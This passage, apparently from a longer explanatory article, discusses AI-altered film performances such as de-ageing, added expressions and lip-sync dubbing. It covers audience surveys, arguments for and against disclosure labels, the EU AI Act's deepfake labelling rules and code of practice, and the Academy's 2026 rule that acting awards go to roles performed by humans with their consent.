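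YouGov also didn't specify in its question about de-ageing whether the actor had agreed, and knowing this could change many answers. When Hub Entertainment Research (2025) asked people what worried them about AI, 61% chose the unauthorized use of somebody's likeness and 59% chose not knowing what is real. Fewer chose the loss of jobs (57%) or copyright infringement (45%). The trade magazine Advanced Television's *Survey* (2026) summarizes Hub's findings as showing that acceptance depends heavily on how film-makers use AI and how open they are about it.

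People don't always act on what they tell pollsters. The version of *Raanjhanaa* with the new ending sold a larger share of its available tickets than the average release, although the film's star had publicly condemned the ending.

### Do altered faces move people less?

There is little direct evidence on whether cinema audiences feel less for a character whose face an artist has changed. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of 22 papers, includes experiments on false memories, trust in news and how viewers felt about their own bodies, but these outcomes don't measure how viewers feel about a film character.

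Viewers often misread the emotions in Neural Emotion Director's altered clips, and a misread expression will probably make them feel the wrong emotion. But an editor would reject such a shot.

Knowing about an edit could also weaken its effect on viewers, even if the edit looks convincing. To test this, researchers could show the same crying scene to two groups and tell only one of them that an artist had added the tear. Nobody seems to have published such a test with film scenes.

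### Why de-aged stars can look wrong

Some critics object to de-ageing itself, so better software wouldn't satisfy them. In *Embrace the Wrinkles! Why Hollywood Should Stop De-Aging Stars*, AARP, the American organization for older people, called the younger Tom Hanks and Robin Wright in *Here* "a bad idea". It urged stars such as Hanks and Harrison Ford, whom effects artists had made younger for *Indiana Jones and the Dial of Destiny* (2023), to resist the temptation.

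Another explanation for the unease is that viewers remember the real young actor. Millions of people know what Ford looked like in 1981, so they compare the new face with the old films and sense that something is off even if the image has no technical fault. Viewers couldn't make that comparison with an unknown actor. Scorsese didn't want exact copies of the young actors in *The Irishman*, so a viewer who remembers Joe Pesci from the 1980s may find his younger face wrong.

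If this explanation is right, older viewers should mind de-ageing more, and YouGov's figures are consistent with that. Of the 15 uses of AI in the survey, only two were more acceptable to people under 30 than to people aged 65 and over: de-ageing (46% against 31%) and re-creating dead actors (23% against 13%). Both bring back faces that older viewers are more likely to remember. The younger group was less accepting of the other 13 uses, including visual effects (49% against 74%).

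This is suggestive, but the gap may have other causes. Older people may dislike the message that a star's wrinkles need hiding, and younger people have grown up with phone filters that change faces. YouGov also asked about the practice in general, not about how any film looked.

Memory can't be the whole explanation either, because the stiff movements in *The Irishman* would look odd even to somebody who had never seen De Niro. The viewer's attachment to a star may matter too. The Ankler's *How Much AI Will Audiences Accept in Movies and Music?* argues that people's one-sided bonds with stars such as Hanks make them especially unwilling to accept AI actors. The same bond could make viewers more accepting of de-ageing, since they still get Hanks's own acting, or less accepting, since they want the face they know.

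### The case for telling the audience

The law firm Bird & Bird argues in *A Clear Lens on AI* that if many people worry about unauthorized likenesses and about not knowing what is real, a studio that hides an edit risks losing their trust when somebody reveals it. The firm contrasts earlier awards contenders, which faced a backlash after failing to mention their use of AI, with newer ones that declared it from the start. One of the newer films, the animated *Ahimsa*, reportedly described its AI tools on its Oscar entry form. But the firm's examples of openness concern AI-made artwork, not actors' faces, and film-makers are more likely to announce uses they expect people to like. The warmer reception of these films therefore doesn't prove that viewers would accept a studio's announcement that it had improved an actor's crying.

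Disclosure can also protect the credit actors get for doing their own crying, but only if the studio tells casting directors and awards voters which scenes it changed. A general notice to the public would be too vague.

An article from Duke University proposes rating films for AI use, much as they are rated for age, with a lower tier for films that use AI only for repetitive production tasks and a higher one for films that use it to generate whole images or sequences. Viewers could then avoid what they dislike. But the amount of AI used is a poor measure of how much an edit matters. On such a scale, the de-ageing in *Here* would rank far above an added half-second smile that makes a character look guilty.

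### The case against

A notice during Connelly's scene in *Blood Diamond* would have drawn attention to an effect that the film-makers wanted nobody to see. Some participants in *Face/Off* feared that recasting would interrupt the fantasy of a film, and a label can do the same even when the edit is invisible.

Labels can also make viewers suspect the wrong shots. In a study by Groh and colleagues, people who were first shown an obvious fake became more suspicious of both real speeches (by 6.3 percentage points) and fake ones (by 7.4). If a notice had the same effect before a film with 30 altered shots out of 1,500, a viewer would suspect about two more altered shots and 93 more untouched ones. A notice may work differently from an obvious fake, but to help viewers find the edits, it would have to raise suspicion of altered shots much more than of untouched ones. Actors could also lose credit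 for scenes that nobody altered.

In June 2026, eight European media associations, including the European Broadcasting Union, objected to the EU's draft labeling guidelines in their *Joint Letter To EVP Virkkunen AI Labelling and Transparency Guidelines* (2026). They warned of "banner blindness", in which people see so many labels that they stop reading them, and argued that labels on harmless material would make trustworthy media look unreliable. They wanted the guidelines to exclude minor changes to content as well as minor technical ones. Their members would have to do the labeling, so they had an interest in minimizing it. Their point about trivial edits is still sound, because a notice on nearly every film can't help viewers choose between films.

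### What the EU requires

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies, including film-makers, to disclose deepfakes that they make with AI. The AI Omnibus, a law that postponed other parts of the act, did not delay this duty, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) describes a later deadline for software companies' separate duty to put machine-readable marks in what their tools produce. They had until December 2, 2026, to do this for tools already on the market before August.

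The act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered sound, images or video that resemble existing people, things or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". Unlike most research definitions, this one doesn't require intent to deceive. The European Commission (2026) published guidelines in July on how to apply it. Ordinary special effects in a film are unlikely to count because audiences expect them, but the guidelines list de-ageing and "simulated performances including parts thereof" among the things that probably do.

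That distinction makes sense if the question is what the actor did. Viewers know that the woman whose business partner is arrested is fictional, but they think the actress really smiled.

The guidelines don't discuss most of the edits in the next table, so the answers are interpretations.

| Edit | Does it count as a deepfake? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| De-ageing with AI | Probably | The guidelines name it |
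| Generating a guilty smile | Probably | It simulates part of a performance |
| Fitting a whole role to another language | Probably | The software generates the mouth throughout |
| Replacing one swear word | Doubtful | It may be too insignificant |
| Removing eye bags with AI | Probably not | Cosmetic adjustments may not count |
| Painting in a tear by hand | No | The act covers only AI |

The last row shows a weakness in the rule for anyone who cares about acting, because a hand-painted tear misleads the audience exactly as much as a generated one.

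The duty is lighter for works that are evidently artistic or fictional. The company must still disclose the deepfake, but in a way that doesn't spoil the display or enjoyment of the work. The Commission's examples include films with de-aged actors, in cinemas or on streaming services, and their trailers.

In June 2026, the European Commission (2026) published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to do this. Companies that sign it use a label with the letters "AI", such as the EU's free "AI modified" icon. A streaming service can put the label beside the picture, and a cinema can put it at the entrance or on the ticket. The code encourages companies to say what they changed, such as a face, but doesn't require it, so a film can satisfy the code without revealing which actor or scene the studio altered.

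Viewers must get the notice by the time they first see the deepfake. Orrick's *EU AI Act — Transparency Obligations for AI-Generated Content (Article 50)* (2026) concludes that a notice in the end credits alone isn't enough. That seems right, since viewers would read it only after watching the film. Confusingly, the code lists end credits among its examples of suitable places. A careful producer will put the notice at the beginning.

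Amazon labels its altered version of *Maxton Hall* "With Lip Sync for English Dub", which suggests that somebody changed the lips but doesn't mention AI. Amazon could argue that this is enough under the act, which requires disclosure that the material is artificially generated or manipulated, but the label wouldn't meet the code's design rules.

The final guidelines partly meet the broadcasters' objection to labelling trivial changes, because they say that changes to "insignificant substantive or technical aspects" might not create a deepfake. The associations also wanted deception to be judged by the effect on the average viewer, but the Commission refused. Altered material can count as deceptive if children or old people are likely to watch it and could mistake it for the real thing.

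A label doesn't replace the actor's consent or override their legal rights. South Korea has had a rule similar to the EU's since January 2026, with lighter requirements for artistic works, while Britain has no specific law on labeling AI in films, according to Bird & Bird.

### Can an altered performance win an Oscar?

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, decided in April 2025 that using generative AI would "neither help nor harm" a film's chances of a nomination. It added a stricter rule for actors in May 2026. For films released in 2026, *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) limits the acting awards to credited roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent". The Academy can also ask a production for more information about its use of generative AI.

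The rule clearly excludes Tilly Norwood, the AI-generated "actress" whom Michigan Public's *Academy announces major overhaul to rules* (2026) uses as its example. It may allow all the edits described here. Hanks would presumably have qualified for *Here*, because he acted the part and agreed to the younger face. The published summary doesn't limit how extensively software may alter a human performance.

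It is also unclear what the human has to consent to. Suppose a studio adds the guilty smile without asking the actress, and voters admire her for it. If "consent" means only agreeing to play the role, she can win an award partly for something she didn't do. If it also includes agreeing to the edit, she could lose her eligibility because of a decision the studio hid from her.

Before Academy members can vote in the final round for best visual effects, they must watch three-minute reels that compare shots before and after the effects work. The rule changes include no similar requirement for the acting awards, so a voter might learn about an added tear only if the film is also competing for the effects award.
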